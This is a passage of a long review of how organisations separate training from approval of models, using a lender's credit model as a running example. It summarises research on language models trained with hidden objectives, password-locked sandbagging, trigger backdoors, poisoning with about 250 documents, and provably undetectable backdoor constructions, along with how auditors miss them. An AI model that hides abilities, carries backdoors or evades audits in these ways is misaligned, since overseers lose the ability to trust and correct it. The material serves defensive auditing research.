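An honest reviewer can still miss a fault. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of new code for managing employees' holidays. Eighty received a version open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form, and 52 of them found this well-known flaw. The other 66 received a version that did not check a number, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Only 14 of them found that flaw, although it is no harder to fix.

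The researchers then warned the reviewers that the code contained a security flaw, without saying which, and let them look again. Thirteen more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the unchecked number. The remaining 60, or 41 per cent of all participants, missed the flaw both times. The researchers had also added an ordinary bug to see whether people were trying, and only about half found it.

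A year later, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions help reviewers find flaws. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Instructions to the reviewers | Number of reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
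|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 19 | 28 |

One sentence of instruction made a very large difference, and the checklists had no statistically significant further effect. Many of the reviewers who weren't given the instruction said they had been looking at other things, such as code structure. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Someone approving a model could easily assume that the tester had checked its security, while the tester was relying on the approver to do it.

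Both experiments relied on online volunteers who earned a $5 donation to charity, and most people who opened the page never finished. The code was new to all the volunteers. Reviewers who know a system well might do better, though in a real company they would also have other work to do.

For the lender, this suggests putting a specific question in the approval request. If the request only says "Please approve the March model", Ben may just glance at the test score. He is more likely to look where a bad retrain would be visible if he is asked, "Has any data source changed since February, and which applicants would now get a different answer?" More than half of the instructed reviewers still missed the logged passwords, so a second reviewer with a different background may be worth the extra cost.

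### AI reviewers

An organisation could have an AI system review a change first and let a person make the decision. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tried this with 29 professional developers, who completed 72 reviews of short programs. Some worked alone, some started from a review by ChatGPT, and some from a supposedly automatic review that listed every fault the researchers had planted.

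Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89 per cent of its comments and mostly looked at the lines it had flagged. They found more minor faults than people working alone, but not a greater number of serious ones. Neither kind of help saved time, because people had to understand each comment and check it against the code. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, so the experiment is out of date as a test of AI, but people's tendency to look where someone else has pointed has probably changed less. If Ben reads an automatic report on the March model first, he may never examine what the report left out.

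Current AI reviewers find much more by themselves, provided the fault is visible in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests of Claude on Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs that required business knowledge to recognise, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the function. One function interpolated between rates by the wrong method, and in all five runs Claude flagged something else and described the method as correct. The percentages are rough because each test had only five functions. A lender's rules contain a lot of this kind of business knowledge. For example, an AI reviewer can't take into account that the lender treats a 30-day payment holiday as on-time payment unless someone has written it down.

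Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used ordinary mistakes instead of planted ones. They collected 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter checks. Three Claude models reviewed every change at three levels of effort, and could run the code and write their own tests. More effort helped, but the best setting, the largest model at high effort, still accepted 45 per cent of the wrong changes.

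Over all 810 reviews, the models accepted 290 of 495 wrong changes (58.6 per cent) and rejected 27 of 315 correct ones (8.6 per cent). Suppose that 16.7 per cent of incoming changes are wrong, which is about the share that the stricter tests find among Django changes of this kind. After a review with those average error rates, the share of wrong changes among the accepted ones would be

(0.167 × 0.586) / (0.167 × 0.586 + 0.833 × 0.914) ≈ 0.11

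The review would reduce the share of wrong changes from about 17 per cent to 11 per cent. That is good value at roughly nine US cents a review for the most expensive model, but the model would be a poor sole approver.

The true miss rate may be lower because, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks. With those 32 excluded, the benefit of more effort was no longer clear. The unflattering result is more believable because two of the three researchers had a commercial reason to prefer a better one. They work at Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review gate.

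### Searching a trained model for a hidden objective

A reviewer can read code but learns little from reading a model's weights. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used a blind audit to test how well people can examine such a model. The researchers trained a language model to pursue high scores from a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. They invented 52 reward-model biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, taught the language model about all of them, and trained it to exploit some. The language model then also exploited biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

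Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

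This is probably the most direct evidence that an approver needs more than the finished model, but it rests on one team without access, which may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data also contained documents that described the biases outright, so searching it was unusually useful. A dishonest data scientist would be unlikely to leave such documents among the loan records.

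All four teams also knew they were looking for something. An approver usually faces a model that is fine, and must avoid rejecting it. For that reason, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five language models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid their abilities in tests, in this case by answering badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to judge which models were sandbagging.

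After 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal activity, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it got two out of five right. Random guessing would probably have done better. The odd habits contributed heavily to the errors by making harmless models look suspicious.

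Further training was the most useful test. After training on one correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at full strength. But some harmless models improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. With one blue team and so few models, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate general error rates. The red team had also trained its models specifically to deceive, so the experiment represents a dishonest insider better than an honest mistake.

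### An audit that runs thousands of times

Human audits are expensive, and a team can't repeat one once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead, so they could run the same audit many times. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to disclose them. One model, for example, favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could then make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

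Using only ordinary conversation, the agent included the right answer among its guesses in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second AI model write many varied text openings, which the suspect model then continued. Tools that read the suspect model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that needed only its outputs.

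How the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The easiest group had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, much as in the audit by Marks and colleagues. The hardest had learned it from example conversations and were then trained more strongly not to confess it. A model retrained in a real company is more likely to learn from examples, as the hardest group did, than from descriptions of its own faults.

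Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and it had a generous ten guesses. Still, reading internal activity helped only modestly, which suggests that much of the three successful teams' advantage in the 2025 audit may have come from the training data rather than the weights.

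### What each kind of access adds

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, varied the auditor's access more systematically. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its language models and wants to stop harmful versions before deployment, a setup very close to an approval gate. They prepared eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. An AI agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

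Access to the training data mattered because several of the harmful models behaved well unless prompted in a specific way. One answered dangerous questions only in a secret code. An auditor asking in plain English would see nothing wrong, but could learn the code from the training examples and ask in it. Other models had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

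The table gives the share of audits of harmful models that raised the alarm, at thresholds that limited false alarms to 1 or 5 per cent of audits of harmless models.

| What the auditor could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the old and new models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
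| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and a test adapted to what the data showed | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of all the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The drop to 4.2 per cent mostly reflects how unstable the 1 per cent column is. Each set of tools was used in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one audit, and a couple of harmless models with very high scores can greatly distort the result. The 5 per cent column is more stable. The jump in that column comes from combining the training data with tests of the model, neither of which is nearly as good alone.

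Repeating the audit also helped. With access to only the data and questions, a single audit detected 5.6 per cent of the harmful cases. When another agent read the reports of ten such audits and gave its own verdict, it detected 49.4 per cent with no false alarms. These agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and a newer model would probably detect more. However, the attackers in the experiment had not adapted to the auditor, and Egler and colleagues expect that a sophisticated attacker could sometimes evade it.

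### Comparing the new version with the old one

An approver of a retrained model nearly always has something that an auditor of a stranger's model lacks, which is the previous version. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, used the previous version to find out what a language model had learned in fine-tuning. For each possible next word v after a text x (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), a language model calculates a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier words. They subtracted the old model's logit from the new one's:

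Δ(v, x) = logit_new(v, x) − logit_old(v, x)

Researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text, noted the words whose logits had risen most at each position, and counted which of these words appeared most often. After fine-tuning on documents about baking, the logits for words such as "cake" can rise even in unrelated text. The shift may be too small to change what the model writes, so someone who only reads its answers would miss it.

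On models with many implanted biases, the method in *Diff Mining* found words related to more than a third of the biases, although the researchers had not specified what to look for. It needs only the two models' output numbers, not the training data or the weights. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a related method that gets the new model to write out what it has learned. This method recovered invented names and figures from the training documents word for word. Both methods worked on models with fairly narrow fine-tuning. A large update on mixed data would leave a trace that is harder to read, though *Diff Mining* still worked when the researchers added twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

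Another method needs the trainer to keep checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) distinguishes harmful fine-tuning from harmless by how the weights change between checkpoints, so Ben can't use this method if Ana's pipeline deletes them when it finishes. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training the model further to reveal hidden behaviours. This can work even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers a behaviour, but the auditor has to supply examples of the behaviour they suspect. The paper presents the method as a proof of concept and gives no error rates.

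A credit model predicts a probability of default instead of a next word, so the lender can run the same past applications through the February and March models and study the applications whose probability changed most. If half of them come from one postcode or one employer, Ben has a good reason to ask Ana about it, even if the model's overall score improved.

### How little poisoned data is enough

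Harmful training data is harder to find by reading when there is very little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the long-held assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make larger data sets safer. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text, mixing in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

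About 250 such documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size. The largest data set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so the backdoor worked even when the poisoned share was that much smaller. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Gibberish is a mild harm, and it is less certain that so few documents could plant subtler behaviour in the largest models. The figure of 250 also doesn't carry over to a credit model built from decision trees. But an approver who reads a random sample shouldn't expect to find a small planted group. If 250 of a million records are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about 78 per cent of the time (0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰).

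An approver who trains a trial model on each new source of data and finds nothing wrong could still approve a harmful mixture. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found in small models that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data, presumably because the contrast teaches the model when to behave normally and when not to. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed that harmful training data can also pass an automatic safety screen.

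A log of where the data came from would help with both problems. Ben may not be able to spot 250 bad records among a million, but he could see from the log that 250 records came from an account that had never supplied any before.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, so better tests will not catch every bad change. In the paper's example, a bank has an outside company train its loan model. The company can then change any application very slightly so that the model approves it, and could sell this service to applicants.

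They gave two constructions, which resist different kinds of inspection. The simpler one works for any model f and uses a digital signature like those on signed model files, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest trainer adds a check that looks for a valid signature in the small details of an application, such as the last digits of the stated amounts:

f′(x) = the trainer's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature
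f′(x) = f(x), otherwise

An approver without the key would have to forge a signature to find an application on which f′ and f differ. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible number of test applications would reveal one, so the two models get effectively the same test scores. This holds even if the approver has the honest model for comparison. The construction protects the attacker only against someone who sends inputs and reads outputs. Anyone who examines how the model works may notice a signature check, which a credit model doesn't need, although they still couldn't trigger it.

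The second construction resists even full inspection, but the proof covers only particular kinds of model. The main kind uses random Fourier features. Training draws many random numbers, uses them to turn each input into a long list of features, and then learns a weight for each feature. The dishonest trainer uses honest data and changes only the first step, drawing the random numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern in it. Someone who knows the pattern can flip the model's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

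An inspector who has the weights and all the training data still can't tell the two distributions apart in any feasible time. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple kind of neural network with random weights in its first layer, under a different hardness assumption. They did not prove the same for decision trees or for large language models trained in the normal way. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and the backdoors in the auditing experiments were often detectable.

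One response is to control the training instead of inspecting the trained model. The second construction works only because the trainer chooses the random numbers. If somebody else supplies them and can confirm that the trainer used them, the trainer cannot hide this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this kind of verified training.

Another reply is to make a backdoor useless without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, used the fact that some functions let a user work out the answer for one input from the answers for others. For a linear function with no constant term,

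f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. The user picks r at random and asks the model about x + r and r, but never about x itself. If x contained a trigger, the random shift has destroyed it. This works only where the true relationship is close to a simple one, such as a linear or polynomial function, and a lender can't be sure that loan defaults are like that.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) studies a different setup, in which the attacker must use a method that works for a randomly chosen trigger and the defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives in a live input. The defender can succeed for some classes of model. This suggests monitoring live inputs as well as reviewing the model, but it guarantees nothing against an attacker who is free to choose the trigger.

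### The evidence an approver should ask for

Suppose Ben receives the March model and its test score. He can run applications through the model and compare its answers with February's, which would reveal many honest mistakes. He would almost certainly miss a hidden trigger, and in practice he could not detect one built with the signature construction. The test score won't help him if a broken payments feed has also corrupted the test loans.

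He could count how many loans each feed marks as unpaid in the training data. A jump from 4 per cent in February to 19 per cent in March would take him a minute to find. He could search the training code for anything that treats certain applications differently, including a signature check. He could also check the record of the run to see which data and settings the pipeline used, how many attempts Ana made, and which random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices) she started from.

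Ben could then repeat the training himself. A credit model made of decision trees may take only minutes to train, and retraining it with the same data, code, software and seed will often produce an identical model. If Ben's copy matches the file in the registry, the registered model came from the inputs he reviewed. It would be better still if Ben chose the seed after Ana submitted her data and code, so that she couldn't try thousands of seeds and keep a convenient one. Poisoned data would produce the same poisoned model both times, so an exact match doesn't show that the model is good.

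To do this, Ben needs permission to start training, which seems to conflict with the rule that nobody may both train and approve. The lender can resolve this by giving him an isolated environment from which he can't register a model. The rule should then forbid anyone from holding both the "register" and "approve" permissions, because a model that Ben trains only for comparison can never reach an applicant. The same arrangement would let someone who approves a language model try the further training that exposed the sandbagging models.

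Repeating a large language model's training is usually too expensive, and the result may not match exactly because parallel computations can finish in a different order each time. The approver therefore has to rely on logs, checkpoints and a comparison with the previous version. These are much less useful if the trainer can edit them, so the training platform should write them directly to storage that the trainer's account can read but not change.

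## Surveys and field data on excess permissions and release approvals

The rules that separate Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's duties work only if their accounts have the permissions the lender thinks they have, and if Ben has time to look at what he approves. Real organisations have trouble with both, although most of the data come from ordinary software and accounting.

### Permissions granted and permissions needed

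Developers often give programs more rights than the programs use. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) measured this in 789 open-source serverless applications written for AWS. Serverless applications consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand, and each function has an identity with its own permissions, much like a service account. The researchers worked out from the code which permissions each function needed and compared these with the permissions its developers had granted.

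Of the 789 applications, 376 (47.7 per cent) had more permissions than they needed. The median number granted was nine, and the median number needed was one. The medians are a better guide than the means of 683 and 2.4, because a few extremely broad grants inflate the means and the paper's introduction gives different ones, 419 and 1.55.

Much of the excess comes from wildcards, patterns that grant many permissions in one line. In 163 applications, a wildcard covered every action in at least one AWS service. A wildcard like this for SageMaker would allow both starting a training job and changing a live endpoint. Ten applications granted every action on every AWS service, so their functions could in principle train and deploy models even if the application had nothing to do with machine learning.

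Sharing permissions between functions is another cause of excess permissions. Nearly nine in ten applications gave all their functions the same set. In one task-management program, five functions shared six permissions and each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Similarly, if a lender built its retraining and release steps as two functions of one application with shared permissions, both functions would be able to retrain and release models.

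These figures describe published code, some of which may never have run in a company. An administrator might tighten the permissions before using an application, or loosen them when something breaks. The software that inferred which permissions each function needs could also have missed some, which would exaggerate the excess.

The 47.7 per cent also can't be used to estimate how many accounts can both retrain and deploy a model. The lender's monthly job would count as having no excess permissions, even though it can release a model alone. An account that couldn't release anything would count as over-privileged if it had an unnecessary right to delete old log files. To count the accounts that can do both, a company would have to list every account that can start training and check which can also change the live model by any route, including borrowed roles and automatic releases.

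Company reports give some evidence about live systems. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) covers 3,307 annual reports by companies listed in the United States. In 238 of them, the company disclosed a material weakness, a flaw in its financial controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Of those companies, 37 per cent had weaknesses in their computer systems. Most of this group reported problems with user access, such as inappropriate rights or accounts that stayed open after someone left. A machine-learning team could easily have the same problems, but an auditor of financial controls would seldom have reason to look there.

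### Approval by a board and approval by a colleague

Many companies send important software changes to a change advisory board, whose members come from outside the team that wrote the change. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey of software professionals by a research group at Google, found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required approval from an outside body or a senior manager.

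DORA rated performance on four measures: how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what share of changes cause a failure. The first two measure speed, and a week-long approval by itself lowers a team's rating on both, so the figure of 2.6 is weak evidence about safety.

The fourth measure, the share of changes that fail, is more relevant. Supporters of formal approval expect it to reduce this share, but DORA found no evidence that it did. (One sentence in DORA's account of an earlier survey implies that formal approval was associated with fewer failures, but DORA's next paragraph contradicts it, so it is probably a mistake.) DORA also found support for the idea that approvals can increase risk. They slow releases down, so teams release larger batches less often, and each batch has a bigger effect on the live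 system. If a committee at the lender met once a quarter, three months of new data and changed training code would go live together. If something went wrong, Ana would struggle to tell which change had caused it.

None of this proves that abolishing the board would make releases safer. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so the failures may have caused the approvals. A bank may also have both fragile old systems and strict approval rules, without either causing the other. And the failure rate counts only changes that went live, so it leaves out any failures a board prevented by rejecting the worst proposals.

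DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change during code review, with automated tests to catch faults early. It agrees that nobody should control a change from end to end, and considers the colleague's approval enough to separate the duties. A small team could easily follow this rule, but the survey did not test it directly. According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, DORA measured whether a team had a clear process by asking respondents whether they understood it, knew the steps and felt confident of getting changes approved in good time. Respondents with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. None of these questions mentions a colleague, so a team could score well on all of them even if its reviewers hardly read the changes.

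The survey's questions about formal approval are also broad. One is whether "an external body" must approve production changes, with a manager given as an example. A lender would probably answer yes whether its credit officer approves a model within an hour or a committee takes a month. The survey results may therefore underrate quick approval by an informed outsider.

DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, repeats the 2019 finding. A separate survey, Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, similarly found that change management was most effective at firms with more automation and less rigid, less manual approval. This is also a correlation, and both companies sell automation tools.

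### When changes outnumber reviewers

A colleague's review also takes time, and AI tools have greatly increased the number of changes waiting for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes accepted into the main code) per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in ten months.

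| Measure | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and dealt with the extra load mostly by approving without comment.

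The percentages understate the increase in code that went live without human review. In the earlier period, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 in the earlier period, and 32 per cent of them, or about 99, had no human review. The number without human review therefore rose roughly ninefold, even though people were reviewing more pull requests in total.

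Yet the revert rate, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show that the missing human reviews had been unnecessary, because AI review expanded at the same time and may have caught what people no longer looked for. The larger number of changes might also have included more safe ones.

A low revert rate can also hide faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverts it. Roughly,

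share reverted = share faulty × chance that someone notices × chance that the team reverts it instead of patching it

Suppose 2 per cent of changes are faulty, staff notice half of the faults, and they revert half of those they notice. They then revert 0.5 per cent of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4 per cent and staff notice only a quarter of the faults, they still revert 0.5 per cent of all changes. These numbers are invented, but people who read less code may well notice fewer faults.

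Bug fixes are also hard to interpret. He and colleagues estimated that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. They warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, so the results do not rule out a decline in quality.

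Rolling back a retrained model is the equivalent of reverting a code change, but it tends to happen even later. If the March model approves too many risky borrowers, the lender may not find out until they default months later. If it refuses good borrowers, the lender may never find out, because applicants who are refused a loan can't show that they would have repaid it. A lender could therefore deploy several bad models in a year without rolling any of them back.

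The company in this study was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for AI tools, so its figures may be extreme. But review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Throughout the study, someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

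The number of comments fell much further. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46 per cent as many on other changes, as they had on all changes in early 2024. An auditor who only checked whether each change had an approval would see little difference between 2024 and 2026. Some of the decline could be harmless if automated tools now handle minor style issues before a person reads the code.

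In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported having more changes to review and described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a burden. Ben could face the same pressure if AI agents let Ana propose a new credit model every working day instead of every month. With 20 models to review in the time he used to spend on one, he would have to skip most of the checks or refuse most of the models. Limiting how many candidates Ana may submit would protect the review better than reminding Ben to be careful.

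### Weak separation in company accounts

Financial reporting has the longest record of how often organisations fail to separate duties, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires yearly assessments. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023) counts the problems that companies and their auditors blamed for ineffective controls in fiscal 2022. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

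| Who assessed the controls | Reports that found them ineffective | Of those, share citing separation of duties | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's managers | 1,740 (24.4%) | 57.8% | About 14% |
| An outside auditor | 257 (7.6%) | 39.3% | About 3% |

The second row is lower mainly because only larger companies need an auditor's opinion. Small companies often have too few accountants to divide the work, and Audit Analytics links the staff shortage to the lack of separated duties. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a later edition of the same review, found ineffective controls at 3.8 per cent of the largest companies and 37.3 per cent of the smallest in fiscal 2025. About three-quarters of the adverse management reports were repeats, and a company that can't afford a second accountant one year often can't afford one the next.

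Larger companies also have this problem. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2024) found that 43 per cent of companies with a material weakness had poor separation of duties or badly designed controls, up from 39 per cent a year earlier. KPMG combines the two causes, so the figure for separation of duties alone would be lower. The combined category was still among the five most common themes in KPMG's 2025 study.

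Technology problems bear more directly on who can change a live model. Auditors cited them in 54.5 per cent of their adverse opinions for fiscal 2022, more than any other problem. Deloitte found that technology played a part in the material weaknesses of 61 per cent of companies that disclosed them in a more recent twelve-month period, and it highlighted failures to control access and changes. Deloitte and KPMG both sell help with these problems, though the underlying disclosures come from the companies.

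Most of these weaknesses concern who can enter, approve or alter accounting records, so the percentages don't apply to model releases. Still, some organizations fail to keep duties separate despite a legal obligation and an annual assessment. Teams that retrain models usually have neither, and there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### Overridden controls and undetected fraud

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 fraud cases investigated by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. The examiners named a lack of controls as the main control weakness in 33 per cent of cases, an override of existing controls in 19 per cent, and a lack of management review in 18 per cent.

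The survey has no separate category for duties that one person should not have combined. A case in which an employee both entered and approved false invoices might be counted under missing controls or missing review. The 19 per cent figure applies more easily to the lender, because an administrator who bypasses a required approval is also overriding a control.

Two or more people took part in 49 per cent of the frauds in the survey. The median loss was $224,000 in those cases and $55,000 when one person acted alone. If a two-person rule prevents frauds by people acting alone, those frauds never reach the survey, and a larger share of the remaining cases involves accomplices. The 49 per cent is therefore not the rule's failure rate, and it could arise whether separation of duties works well or hardly matters.

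Comparing detected frauds at companies with and without separation of duties cannot establish whether separation reduces fraud, because a second person may also make fraud easier to discover. Suppose there are 500 companies of each kind. Those without separation have 50 frauds and detect 40 per cent of them, or 20. Those with separation have 25 frauds and detect 80 per cent, also 20. A survey of detected cases would show no difference, although separation had halved the number of frauds. Tips expose more frauds than any other method, 43 per cent in the ACFE data. More than half of the tips come from employees, and a colleague who sees part of the process is better placed to give one.

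Companies also often fail to disclose control weaknesses. Rice and Weber studied companies that later had to correct their accounts and that had control weaknesses at the time of the errors. Only 32.4 per cent had reported a material weakness during that period, according to their summary, *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011). Most of the others had stated that their controls were effective.

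Disclosures still have some value as a warning of fraud. A study publicised by the American Accounting Association (2017) found that fraud later came to light 80 to 90 per cent more often at companies with material weaknesses than at companies generally. The link came entirely from weaknesses that gave people a general opportunity to commit fraud. But auditors had reported a material weakness before only 36 of the 127 frauds in the study.

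A company that retrains models could get less biased data by closely examining randomly chosen past releases. At the lender, someone other than Ana and Ben could pick five releases a year, retrain each model from its recorded data, and check whether the approval request had mentioned everything that changed. Five releases would be too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, but they would include models that nobody had suspected.

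## Incidents: changes that skipped review and changes that passed it

Few companies examine randomly chosen releases and publish the results, so outsiders mostly learn about bad changes from failures big enough to make the news. Seven cases from 2012 to 2026 are relevant to who should be able to change a live system. In each, the useful questions are who could make the change, who could put it live, whether there was a gate, and whether separating training from deployment would have stopped it. The answers often depend on what the company chose to disclose.

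### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. xAI let the public read Grok's system prompt, and in February 2025 users found a new instruction in it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin wrote that an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed it once people complained. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that "the system is working as it should".

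Babuschkin seems to have meant that open prompts had let the public catch the problem. But users caught it only after Grok had started giving altered answers, and by his own account one employee could both write a change and deploy it. He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". If xAI relied on its staff knowing to ask first, a new employee was more likely than others not to ask.

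In the second incident, on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions one user who had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI announced that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The company wrote in its statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

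If that is accurate, xAI had a review process by May and someone bypassed it. The company did not name the person or give technical details. Grok posted that a "rogue employee" was to blame, but a chatbot's replies are not evidence of what happened inside the company.

The missing detail matters because a person can get around a review in several ways. A colleague might have approved the change without reading it, an administrator might have used a bypass, or someone might have edited the live prompt directly without touching the file that reviewers look at. More careful reviewers would help only in the first case.

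xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The company did begin publishing prompts on GitHub that month. Publication helps outsiders notice a bad line, as it had in February, though it depends on the published text matching the one in use.

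Only the extra checks would stop a change before it reached users, and outsiders can't easily test those checks. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI blamed on an update to code upstream of the chatbot. The update had been active for 16 hours, a long time for a company with a round-the-clock monitoring team, whether or not anyone had reviewed the change.

Neither prompt incident involved retraining, so even a strict separation between the people who train Grok and the people who deploy it would not have covered either change. xAI needed to make sure the live chatbot could load only a reviewed prompt.

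### A server that one technician missed

The best-documented case is much older and comes from ordinary software. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in one morning after a faulty software release. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

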